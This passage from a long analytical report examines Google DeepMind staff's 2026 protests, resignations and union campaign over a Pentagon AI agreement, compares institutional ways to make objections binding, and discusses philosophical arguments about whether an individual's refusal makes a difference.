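First he tried to show Dean that colleagues would support him. In February he posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel, urging Google to stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 people reacted with a heart. He wrote to them privately and, with friends, collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean within a day or two, though Transformer reports over 100. The hearts helped him find willing signatories without asking anyone to be the first to sign in public.

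In March Turner, encouraged by an organiser, approached Dean about a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, and Dean signed it. Turner says he was responsible for eight of the 18 DeepMind signatures on the brief. On 18 March the New York Times reported, citing anonymous sources, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018, and that the brief had added to their concern that Google might back out again.

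This is the best evidence that the 2018 protest still mattered eight years later, though the protest affected the Pentagon's trust in Google, not Google's own rules. The evidence also supports Turner's claim that he made the Pentagon more hesitant. Any delay was short, because Google signed less than six weeks after the report.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for Google to use in negotiations. Its contract terms would have ruled out targeting without human control and bulk profiling of people, but allowed uses such as missile defence. A review body chosen by the chief scientist would have advised on contracts. Google's cloud division would have held two of the seven seats, and no review could have delayed a contract by more than ten days. Executives could still have overruled the body, but a yearly report to AI staff would have disclosed any such decision.

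Turner's proposal would have changed decision rights, the deepest level, and he had designed it to place little burden on Google's salespeople. He met Dean for lunch on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. In April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff assess it. They passed him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but expected an answer to take months. The senior staff never gave him an answer. At 11.45 at night, he learned from a group chat that Google had signed.

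Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because he thinks a threat would have won at least one binding restriction. The lack of such a restriction is weak evidence, since Dean could have made a threat that failed. Turner also expects that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, leaving Google to sign without binding restrictions or walk away.

In August Turner added a note saying that Dean had left Google and that no public information connected the departure to the Pentagon. The agreement stayed in force, but that doesn't show that a threat in March would have failed, because Google had already committed to the Pentagon by August. Turner had relied on one person because he feared that Google would break up a larger group with retention bonuses. This left him with no other way to press Pichai when Dean did not act as Turner had hoped.

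### Four resignations

René Mayrhofer, Android's director of platform security, told colleagues in May that he was leaving. He had signed the Maven letter in 2018. In his farewell post, *Why I’m Forced to Say Farewell* (2026), he complained that managers neither told staff about the military deals nor debated them with staff. He also objected to Google's retreat from its climate goals. He worked on phone security, so his departure did not reduce the work done on the Pentagon's systems.

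Turner left on 9 June. In July he wrote that he knew of only one other person, Mayrhofer, who had left over the deal.

Andreas Kirsch said in April that he was "incredibly ashamed" to be a DeepMind scientist, but he stayed until October. Besides his complaint that Google had no veto, he argued that current models were "not robust enough" for military use, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Google could in principle answer this technical objection with test results.

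Sofia Liguori resigned later the same month. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that she had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids. She objected to Google's work for Israel as well as for the Pentagon. She told the BBC that her colleagues feared for their careers and felt watched. Google denied that staff lacked safe ways to raise concerns.

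All four resignations came after Google had signed the agreement, so they could not have prevented it. They could still have led Google to renegotiate, as OpenAI had done, but there is no public sign that they did. On 1 December, Dennis (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI*, still described the agreement as in force. Google did not respond to his requests for comment. In London, DeepMind staff had meanwhile asked Google to recognise a union, and the company told Fortune (2026) that the request was at an early stage.

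### Why Google gave way in 2018 but not in 2026

The later protest was much smaller. The roughly 4,000 signatures in 2018 represented nearly 5 per cent of the workforce of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had about 85,000 employees that spring. Alphabet had grown to about 190,000 employees by the start of 2026, so the later protest's 1,000 signatures represented about half of one per cent. Some explanations for the different outcomes concern why fewer people protested, and others concern why Google might have refused the protesters' demands even if more people had signed.

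Public events and documents support parts of several explanations, particularly those about rival suppliers and government pressure. The claim that employees have lost bargaining power rests mostly on the opinions of people who took part in the protests. No public document shows why Pichai decided as he did.

Nolan interviewed Laura Nolan, a former Google employee with the same surname who had resigned over Maven. She said that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers and made organising harder. Google did announce 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, but the effect of layoffs on this protest is her judgement.

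The weak labour market also explains some employees' position better than others'. A cloud engineer might reasonably fear not finding another job, but leading AI researchers remained scarce and well paid. A drone company's chief executive told Dennis that Google staff could act on their principles because of their AI salaries. Many of the letter's signatories worked at DeepMind, yet Google refused them too. A weak labour market could explain why fewer people signed, but not why Google ignored the employees it would have found hardest to replace.

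The Pentagon had alternatives to Google. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms by early May. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

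A refusal by Google would therefore probably have had little effect on what the Pentagon could do. It is less clear that this explains Google's choice, because Amazon and Microsoft were already competing for military work when Google gave up Maven in 2018. By 2026, however, almost every large competitor had accepted the same broad terms, so Google could describe them as an industry consensus, as Walker did, and staff could no longer argue that Google was doing something unusual.

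Google's Maven team was working on a particular military task, which employees could identify and object to. Gemini is a general-purpose product, the same for a school, a bank and an army. An engineer who improves its reasoning improves it for all of them and cannot withhold the improvement from the army alone. The anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that people might use "the things I've pushed to improve" to cause harm.

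The contracts support the factual part of this explanation, because they cover general access to Gemini rather than a single project. Selling general access may have made staff less likely to act, but it could also have made them more likely to, since it gave thousands of people who had never worked for a military customer a reason to object. Mayrhofer and Liguori both resigned over uses far from their own jobs. But the more widely a company spreads responsibility for a product, the harder it is for a small team to hold up a sale by refusing to do its part.

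**Pressure on Anthropic.** The supply-chain designation showed Google what a refusal might cost. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business. A judge in California struck down a parallel designation in August, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, but Google could not have known in April that this would happen.

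The court cases are strong evidence that the pressure was real, but not that it determined Google's decision. Turner thinks executives were afraid of the administration, and notes that Google also faced government monopoly cases. The pressure may have influenced when Google signed and how little it asked for, but it cannot have started the reversal, because Google removed its weapons pledge in February 2025, a year before the dispute with Anthropic, and was supplying GenAI.mil by December 2025. OpenAI faced the same government and still obtained some tighter wording.

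Laura Nolan said that after Maven, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. If so, employees had fewer ways to see who agreed with them, and in Granovetter's model a petition grows only when people can see that others have signed. But the forums were not entirely closed, since Turner still received 125 hearts on one.

The evidence for secrecy about the deal is better. Turner, Mayrhofer and the anonymous researcher each said independently that Google had not told its staff, and Walker's newsletter note fits their accounts. The researcher added that some colleagues had not even heard of the protest letter a week after the signing. That would help explain why so few people signed the letter, though not why Google ignored the signatures it received.

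Google had not announced Maven to its staff either, and employees found out after the company had signed. They still won, partly because the contract was due to expire in March 2019 and managers could end the work by not renewing it. The published excerpts of the 2026 agreement give no end date. If it has one, employees who want different terms would have a stronger case before Google renews it than on the day it signed.

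## Turning an objection into a lasting rule

Google's managers could delete the company's 2018 weapons pledge because nobody else had a say in keeping it. An objection is more likely to outlast the person who made it if someone other than management can enforce it, such as individual employees, a reviewer with a veto, a union or a legislature. Some event still has to trigger that power, and the employer can usually find a way around it.

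### A contractual right to refuse

DeepMind staff have asked for an individual right to turn down projects on moral grounds. The Abortion Act 1967 created a similar right in British medicine. Nobody has a duty to participate in an abortion to which they conscientiously object, unless the woman needs it to save her life or prevent grave permanent injury. Individual doctors and nurses can use this right when a manager assigns them the work.

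In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled on the scope of that right. Mary Doogan and Concepta Wood, Catholic midwives who co-ordinated a labour ward in Glasgow, did not want to delegate, supervise or support their colleagues' work on abortions. The court held that "participate" means taking a hands-on part in the treatment, so the midwives could not refuse those supporting tasks.

If a clause were read in a similar way, most DeepMind staff would gain little from it. An engineer told to build a targeting tool could refuse, but one who improves Gemini's reasoning for every customer is further removed from any air strike than the midwives were from the treatment. A useful clause would have to cover work on general models that the company sells to armies. Staff would also need to know who the customers are, because they can't refuse to work on a deal they haven't heard about.

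Employers can also avoid the problem by not hiring objectors. Several Swedish clinics declined to employ Ellinor Grimmark, a midwife who would not assist with abortions, and in 2020 the European Court of Human Rights rejected her complaint.

Roughly two thirds of gynaecologists in Italy object to performing abortions. Autorino, Mattioli and Mencarini (2020), in *The impact of gynecologists' conscientious objection on abortion access*, found that where more gynaecologists objected, women waited longer and more often travelled to another region. So individual refusals can together constrain a service, at least when most of the specialists refuse.

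Legislators wrote these rights to protect doctors' consciences, and Italian law still requires hospitals to provide the treatment. An AI company could likewise grant a right to refuse and staff its military projects with employees who don't object to them. Managers might find those projects easier to run, since the employees most likely to argue would no longer be in the meetings. The right would still help an objector who wants to stay, because it would protect her from being fired for refusing and so let her keep her influence inside the company.

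### Authority to stop the work

Someone who refuses a task withdraws only her own work, while someone with stop-work authority can halt everybody's. Assembly workers at Toyota have this authority and pull a cord when they see a problem. Kazuhiro Mishina (1992) described the company's Kentucky plant in *Toyota Motor Manufacturing, U.S.A., Inc.*, a Harvard Business School case. Each worker there pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift, so often that it took no special courage. Typically one of those pulls stopped the line, and for the others a team leader dealt with the problem before the line had to stop.

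A 2013 US federal rule requires offshore oil operators to let anyone stop work that poses an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Work can resume only when the person with ultimate authority on the facility decides the danger has passed, and the operator must document that decision.

The rule followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster, which killed 11 people in April 2010. But Transocean, which owned the rig, already had a policy that anyone aboard could stop a job. Hours before the blowout, a pressure test on the well gave a reading that should have alarmed the crew. They accepted a colleague's explanation, the "bladder effect", and nobody stopped the work. Investigators later dismissed that explanation. People can use this authority only if they recognise a danger, so it offers little protection against risks they have learned to explain away.

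Stopping is easier when the trigger is a missing step that anyone can see. *Eliminating catheter-related bloodstream infections in the intensive care unit* (Berenholtz et al., 2004) describes a unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital that let nurses stop a doctor who broke the guidelines while inserting a catheter. Infections fell from 11.3 per 1,000 catheter days in early 1998 to none in late 2002. The unit also introduced a checklist and other measures, and infections fell in a comparison unit too, so the nurses' authority explains only an unknown part of the improvement. For the safety engineer, "no logs, no sale" would be a better rule than "stop if the sale is dangerous", because people would have to argue each time about whether a sale was dangerous.

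AI companies have tried giving reviewers a veto over launches. OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. Kevin Roose reported in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (The New York Times, 2024) that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests used GPT-4, then confirmed that some had used an early version. The board could refuse approval, but Microsoft was able to release the model without asking for it. A veto is harder to bypass if the release software blocks every model until the reviewers approve it.

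### Channels for dissent

A formal dissent channel gives the objector a hearing but does not change who makes the decision. The US State Department opened its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. A diplomat who disagrees with a policy can write to the Policy Planning Staff, the secretary of state's in-house advisers. The staff must circulate the message to senior officials and reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. The department's rules forbid reprisals.

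Archer Blood, the consul general in Dacca, sent an early message signed by 20 of his colleagues. They objected to American silence while Pakistan's army killed civilians in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon kept his policy, and Blood lost his post. The historian Hannah Gurman argued in *The Other Plumbers Unit* (2011) that the department designed the channel largely to contain dissent and keep it out of the newspapers. A channel with that purpose can still carry useful warnings, but the number of messages is a poor measure of its success.

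In July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the city could fall soon after American troops left, the Wall Street Journal reported the following month. They urged the department to start evacuation flights by 1 August. The day after the message, the department announced flights for Afghans who had worked with American forces, but it had already been planning them. Kabul fell on 15 August. The message reached the secretary of state, as the channel intends, but there is little sign that it changed the timetable.

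NASA's version gives dissenters more support. During Columbia's last flight in 2003, engineers asked for images of the wing that foam had hit, but managers did not get them. The accident investigators recommended an independent technical authority to control safety requirements and any waivers. NASA then gave its engineering and safety officials a line of authority separate from the managers who ran the schedule. Under its formal dissent process, the two sides write down the facts together and take the disagreement up a level at a time, to the head of the agency if necessary.

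The new arrangement was seriously tested before the shuttle Discovery flew in July 2006. Christopher Scolese, NASA's chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, its head of safety, opposed launching until engineers had redesigned parts of the fuel tank that might shed foam. Michael Griffin, the agency's administrator, decided to fly. The two men did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, and they recorded their reasons. Discovery returned safely, which doesn't prove that Griffin was right. But he knew who objected and why, whereas the officials who approved Challenger's launch did not, according to the Presidential Commission.

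A channel that gives management 60 days to reply would not help the safety engineer if the sale closes on Friday. She would also need a rule that the sale can't close until management replies. Without that rule, management could sign the contract first and still answer her within the deadline.

### A pledge that the company can rewrite

People who leave one company can write their concerns into the policies of another. The former OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic did so in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' dangerous capabilities. Anthropic would run the tests that could trigger a pause, and its own leaders would decide what the results required.

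The policy did affect releases. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety plans and regular risk reports. The original commitment lasted about two years and five months, less than half as long as Google's weapons pledge.

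The case for the change is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, less careful companies will lead the field and nobody will be safer, which may well be true. But a pledge to pause matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, because a company with a comfortable lead can pause anyway. The exception therefore removes the pledge when Anthropic would have the most to lose by keeping it. The October 2024 version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without such safeguards.

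Anthropic could amend its policy, so it did not have to evade it. The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company and help choose its directors. Employees have no vote on these changes. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their safety frameworks, but they can still make the changes.

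Anthropic's pauses in August 2026, six months after it dropped the pledge, show that a company can pause work without a written commitment. But halting part of its work for a few weeks is a far smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause Anthropic had once promised.

### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Staff at DeepMind in London want a power that management could not withdraw on its own. Khalili (2026), in *Google DeepMind Unionization Talks Are Off to a Rocky Start*, dates their campaign to February 2025, when Google's parent company removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at the laboratory voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition, which obliges an employer to negotiate with a union.

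Some headlines reported this as a vote to unionise. Google told Fortune that no such vote had taken place, which was right in the sense that only existing CWU members had voted. The 98 per cent result is therefore weak evidence of their colleagues' views.

The campaigners wanted Google to stop Israel and the US military from using its AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. They also asked it to restore the pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. An employee quoted in The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) said that management had ignored two petitions, each with hundreds of signatures, and had given only "non-answers" to questions at staff meetings. If negotiations also failed, staff might hold a "research strike", stopping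 work likely to bring major improvements to products such as Gemini.

The CWU and a second union, Unite, wrote to the head of Google UK and gave her ten working days to respond. On 19 May, management refused to recognise the unions but offered to talk through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service (CWU, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, 2026). A Google spokesperson said the company valued "constructive and direct dialogue" with its employees (Muvija M, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026).

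DeepMind sent human resources staff but no senior managers to the first meeting, on 1 July, which John Chadfield of the CWU called "a time-wasting exercise". An employee read out a letter alleging that Google had closed or restricted internal chat groups, stopped staff from replying to company messages about the union, and reprimanded people who tried to get round these restrictions. Several people told Khalili that HR representatives interrupted the reading twice. DeepMind denied that talks had stalled. It said the right people had attended, and that the first task was to define which staff the unions wanted to represent.

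Further meetings brought no agreement. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the independent tribunal that can order an employer to recognise a union. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED report, quotes Chadfield as saying management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to staff both for and against a union.

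By 1 December the ballot had not taken place and had no public date. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, described it as coming soon and said that the union would represent 1,200 people. Fortune reported around 1,000 in May, and the CWU said over 1,000. WIRED, reporting on the application, gave roughly 1,000 in "product-focused roles". These may be different groups, since a count of the whole London office would include people outside product work. The number that matters is the size of the bargaining unit, the group of workers the union would negotiate for. The two sides must agree on that group, or the committee must decide it.

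According to the committee's guide, *Statutory Recognition*, at least 10 per cent of the proposed unit must belong to the unions (100 people in a unit of 1,000, or 120 in one of 1,200). The committee has ten working days, which it can extend, to decide whether to accept the application. If the two sides then disagree about the unit, they have 20 working days to settle it, and the committee has another ten to rule. If each stage took its full time, a disputed unit would be settled in about mid-January 2027, and any ballot would come after that.

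According to *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), unions no longer need the support of 40 per cent of the unit to win a ballot, only a majority of those who vote. In a unit of 1,200, the old rule required at least 480 votes in favour, whereas 251 are now enough if 500 people vote. The organisers told Steinhorn that they hope more than half the office will vote.

Once the committee accepts an application, the unions can also ask for an independent person to send their material to everyone in the unit. That would partly make up for the closed chat groups, since undecided staff would receive the campaign's material without having to look for it. The employer must not threaten or reward people to influence the result, and if it disobeys an order to remedy such conduct, the committee can declare the union recognised.

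After a defeat, the same union could not apply again for substantially the same staff for three years. Technology workers do not always vote for a union. In November 2026, UK staff at the video game company Rockstar rejected recognition by 1,163 votes to 381, according to Engadget's *Workers at GTA 6 studio Rockstar Games vote overwhelmingly against union recognition*. The process can also be slow. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) went against the union more than a year later.

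An employer can block an application if it already has an agreement with another union that covers even one worker in the unit. Google does not appear to have done this. It reached an agreement with another union, Prospect, in November, but Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules* describes only a right for Prospect to speak to Google's British staff.

### What the union could bargain over

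Even a clear victory would not require Google to discuss its military customers, because recognition ordered by the committee covers only pay, hours and holidays. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's management cites this limit to argue that staff cannot negotiate over which contracts or technologies they work on. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* likewise reported that business strategy and corporate governance were understood to fall outside collective bargaining.

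Management is right that the law cannot force it to bargain over a right to refuse. But employers and unions may agree to bargain over subjects the law does not require, so Google could negotiate such a right if it chose to. The unions would have to persuade or pressure it to do so.

Courts have read the three subjects fairly broadly. The airline Jet2 accepted only a limited duty to negotiate with its pilots' union about rostering, but the union won its appeal in 2017 (Employment Cases Update, *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd*, 2017). A court would have to read "hours" much more boldly to include a clause about military projects, because the clause would govern what DeepMind's researchers work on rather than when they work, which is what rosters set for pilots.

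Recognition would also require the employer to inform or consult union representatives about large redundancies and, if the union asks, about health and safety and training, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). A union can also seek an order for information it needs for bargaining, but the order would probably not cover a classified contract.

The demands also differ in whether staff could lawfully strike over them. British law protects strikes over terms of employment, but a strike against a foreign policy or a customer may not qualify. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to apartheid South Africa. The Court of Appeal ruled against the union, but Lord Denning suggested that the dispute might have been lawful if the union had demanded a contract term excusing members from such broadcasts. In the House of Lords in 1982, Lord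 Cross warned that a union cannot turn a political dispute into an employment dispute just by asking for a contract term. The right to refuse is therefore the campaign demand most likely to support a lawful strike, though a court could still rule against it.

The campaign's strength may lie outside the legal process. Steinhorn's sources, who support the union, say DeepMind worries about losing researchers and has had no layoffs in years. That gives the staff some bargaining power, although Google also develops Gemini in the United States and could move some work there.

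Publicity seems to have had an effect already. When Sofia Liguori resigned in October, she released DeepMind's employment contract, which forbids researchers from ever disparaging the company. Steinhorn reports that the company now wants to amend those clauses, including for people who have already signed. If it does, staff will gain a freedom to criticise the company that no committee could have ordered. That would be largely due to Liguori's resignation, which followed months of organising.

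### "Pacing the Frontier"

Some employees have asked for a rule that would bind every company. In July 2026, a thousand AI company workers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter to the US government with that aim. A law could solve the problem Anthropic cited when it dropped its pledge, because competitors within the law's reach would have to stop too.

The thousand signatories are a tiny share of their companies' employees, but most of those employees do not build advanced models. Officials have reason to listen when people who build these models ask for limits on their own work.

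By September, company leaders were backing similar ideas. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on the 9th, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The title resembles the letter's, which suggests that he was responding to the same campaign. It does not show that the letter changed his mind, because the summer's break-ins and Jacob Coxon's resignation could also have influenced him. But Mark Zuckerberg, whose staff at Meta had also signed the letter, implied that the industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

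The government's main response so far has been a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories of the letter had asked the government to act, but the accord depends on companies keeping their word, as Anthropic's pledge did. The FRONTIER Act would impose legal duties, but it reached the House in the same month as the letter, so its sponsors must have started drafting it before they could have known how many people would sign.

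### How deep each device goes

| Device | Level of change so far | What would take it deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Right to refuse | Written rule in medicine, and only a demand at DeepMind | Enough specialists refusing together to change the project |
| Stop-work authority | Working routine at Toyota, and decision rights where a reviewer has a real veto | A reviewer whom the sales department cannot overrule |
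| Dissent channel | Working routine for hearing objections | A rule that the launch waits for the reply |
| Company safety policy | Written rule, with some effect on Anthropic's releases | An outside body whose consent the company needs for changes |
| DeepMind union | No recognition yet, though publicity may change a written rule on criticism | Google's agreement to bargain over projects |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Statements by executives | A law with a regulator to enforce it |

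Union recognition would change who makes some decisions, because Google would have to negotiate pay, hours and holidays for these staff. It would not change how Google deploys AI. A right to refuse would let each employee decide only about their own work, and the company would still choose its customers.

Stop-work authority can change only a company's routine or also who makes the decision, depending on who may restart the work. If the safety engineer can halt a sale and the vice-president can restart it the same afternoon, the routine has changed but the vice-president still decides whether to sell. The inspection rule would make a deeper change if the agency could not renew its access to the model until the inspector had filed a report, and if the inspector answered to someone with no sales target.

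## Choosing to refuse, leave or stay when the effect is uncertain

Suppose the vice-president has rejected even the quarterly inspector, and the company has no union and no reviewer with a veto. Its employees have no right to refuse work. The next sale without logs closes at the end of the month. The safety engineer can test the model for that sale, refuse to test it, or resign, and she can't tell in advance what any of these would achieve. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about a chemist in much the same position.

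### George and the keener chemist

The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist isn't keen on it either, but he points out that the research will continue regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably push the research harder.

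So if George refuses, the research speeds up and his family stays poor. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone, so on these facts they would tell him to take the job. Williams expected many people to doubt that this could be right. In the replaceability model used earlier for resignations, George's refusal would be more than offset, because the laboratory would get more work from his replacement than he withheld.

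The argument depends largely on facts that George has heard only from the man recruiting him. An employer with a vacancy has an incentive to say that someone else is waiting, and that person may be less able or take a year to find. The argument also holds only if nobody would react to George's refusal. Williams accepts that nobody would in his case, since his choice is private and his fellow chemists have probably already made up their minds.

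An AI researcher who resigns in public may also influence other people. Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, argued that acts of moral independence help create a climate in which social pressure is weaker and people treat the views of the powerful with less reverence. In Granovetter's model, one more visible objector can be enough to prompt another person to object. But Williams warned against inventing remote effects to reach the answer that seems respectable. An engineer who would tell nobody why she left can't count inspiring her colleagues as a reason to leave.

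### Where the no-difference argument goes wrong

Glover was a consequentialist about such cases, judging acts by their results. He thought that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but that people are far too quick to believe their own acts make no difference. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on his essay, explains several of the errors behind this belief.

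One error is the "size illusion", in which people dismiss the good they can do because the whole problem is so much larger. A donor who can't end a famine may conclude that her money achieves nothing, even though it could keep one person alive. Similarly, an engineer who can't stop military AI might still stop one sale to an agency, and that could matter a great deal to the people the agency would have used the model on.

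Another error is to treat a contribution as zero because nobody could notice it. Glover imagined 100 villagers who each have 100 baked beans for lunch, and 100 bandits who each steal one plateful. The next time, each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but each bandit still eats 100 beans and the villagers still lose all their lunches. Glover concluded that each bandit should be held responsible for a hundredth of the harm. Thousands of engineers who each improve a model slightly are in a similar position if an army uses the model to do harm.

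However, dividing up the harm can give the wrong answer. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, called this "share-of-the-total" view the first of five mistakes in moral mathematics. In his example, floodwater threatens 100 trapped miners, and a lift will save them if four people stand on a platform. If five people come, the view credits each with saving 20 lives. But the fifth should leave if she could save ten other people elsewhere, because the other four can save the miners without her. If only four can come, the view credits each with 25 lives, yet anyone who leaves to save 50 people elsewhere lets 100 die. Parfit instead compares everything that happens if a person stays with everything that happens if she goes. By that test, a safety engineer whose colleagues can block a sale without her is free to do more good in another job, but if the block needs all of them, her resignation would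 let the sale go ahead.

This way of counting seems to support the older chemist, since the research goes ahead whatever George does. The second mistake Parfit identifies is to look only at single acts. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. The four people who approve the engineer's sale could each say that the others would have let it through, but they are together responsible for it.

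That doesn't quite settle George's case, because George could take the job to slow the research down. In another of Parfit's examples, a man is about to die painfully from poison. A second person saves somebody else's life in a way that unavoidably kills the man at once, without pain. Parfit thinks the second person acts rightly, because he saves a life and makes the poisoned man no worse off. Someone who takes a harmful job that will exist anyway, and reduces the harm, has a similar defence. That defence would not cover someone who takes the job for the salary and then works as hard as the keener candidate would have.

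### A small chance of tipping a decision

An objection may have only a slight chance of achieving anything, but could achieve a lot if it succeeds. Parfit considers it another mistake to ignore such chances. He cites an estimate that one voter in a large, closely fought American state has about a one in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. If the better candidate's victory were worth an average of $50 to each of the 200 million Americans of the time, the total benefit would be $10 billion. One vote would then have an expected benefit of $100, which is more than it costs most people to vote.

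He makes the same point about nuclear engineers. A one in a million daily chance that a component fails disastrously is not negligible, because many reactors with many such components would soon produce a catastrophe. Similarly, a fault that appears once in a million uses of an AI model is not negligible if people use the model a million times a day.

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) applied this reasoning to a shopper who thinks that her one chicken cannot affect how many chickens farmers raise in misery. Suppose that the butcher orders another crate of 25 whenever he has sold 25. She has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order that affects 25 chickens, so on average her purchase causes one chicken to suffer. If a crate held 100, her chance would fall to 1 in 100 but the order would be four times as large, so she doesn't need to know the size of the crate to work out the average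 effect.

Kagan allowed one exception. If the shopper knew that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken that day, hers would be the 67th, and the butcher would order two crates with or without it, so her purchase would not add to the suffering. If what the older chemist tells George is true, he is in the same position and can't cite a small chance of making a difference as a reason to refuse.

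The calculation also suits a butcher's shop better than an AI company. The butcher has to order about as many chickens as he sells, so although one customer's choice has only a small chance of triggering an order, the size of the order makes up for it. A company doesn't have to give way in proportion to the number of people who object. Google postponed a feature after nine engineers refused to build it, but kept its Pentagon agreement after hundreds of employees signed a letter.

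Budolfson (2018, *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*) makes a related objection to Kagan, rejecting the appeal to expected consequences. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), he argues that a supply chain may contain buffers, such as spare stock, and that a buyer who knows about them can be confident that she is nowhere near a threshold. Her chance of making a difference is then much lower than the average suggests. Julia Nefsky (2016, *Featured Philosop-her*) agrees that some chances are so small that for practical purposes the act won't make a difference, and adds that some acts have no chance of making one.

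An invented petition shows how much the assumed chance of changing the outcome matters. If managers receive 500 signatures, they will require logs that would protect 20,000 people from wrongful arrest. If an engineer signs, they will move her off testing, and faults she would have caught will harm five people. Her signature changes the outcome only if exactly 499 others sign. She has forecast how many others will sign, and thinks there is about a two in three chance that her forecast is within 20 signatures of the actual number (a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20).

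| Other signatures she expects | Chance that hers is decisive | Expected number protected | Net effect of signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 50 | 400 | 395 more people protected |
| 440 | 1 in 3,900 | 5 | About even |
| 400 | 1 in 10 million | 0.002 | 5 fewer people protected |

Lowering the forecast from 500 to 400 makes her signature about 200,000 times less likely to matter. But the last row assumes that she knows the managers' threshold, which employees rarely do. Suppose she still expects 400 other signatures but thinks the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 401 to 600. Her chance of being decisive rises to about 1 in 400, and signing protects an expected 50 people. So Kagan's reply works best for people who know little about how their managers decide. If she has watched them ignore two larger petitions, she should lower her estimate.

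Kagan also had to deal with acts whose effects nobody could notice. He imagined a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each of which supposedly raises the current too little for the victim to feel. He argued that at least one switch must make a noticeable difference, because the victim says he is in no pain when all the switches are off and in agony when they are all on, so his answer must change at some switch. Nefsky disputed this argument, and Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, finds that she exposed serious shortcomings in it without showing that its conclusion is wrong.

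### Taking part in what others do

An employee can believe that her refusal would change nothing and still not want to be part of the work. Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) explains why that might be reasonable. On his view, people act together when each intends to do her part in a shared project, and each is then an "inclusive" author of what they do together. She can say "we did it", and must answer for the results even if they would have been the same without her.

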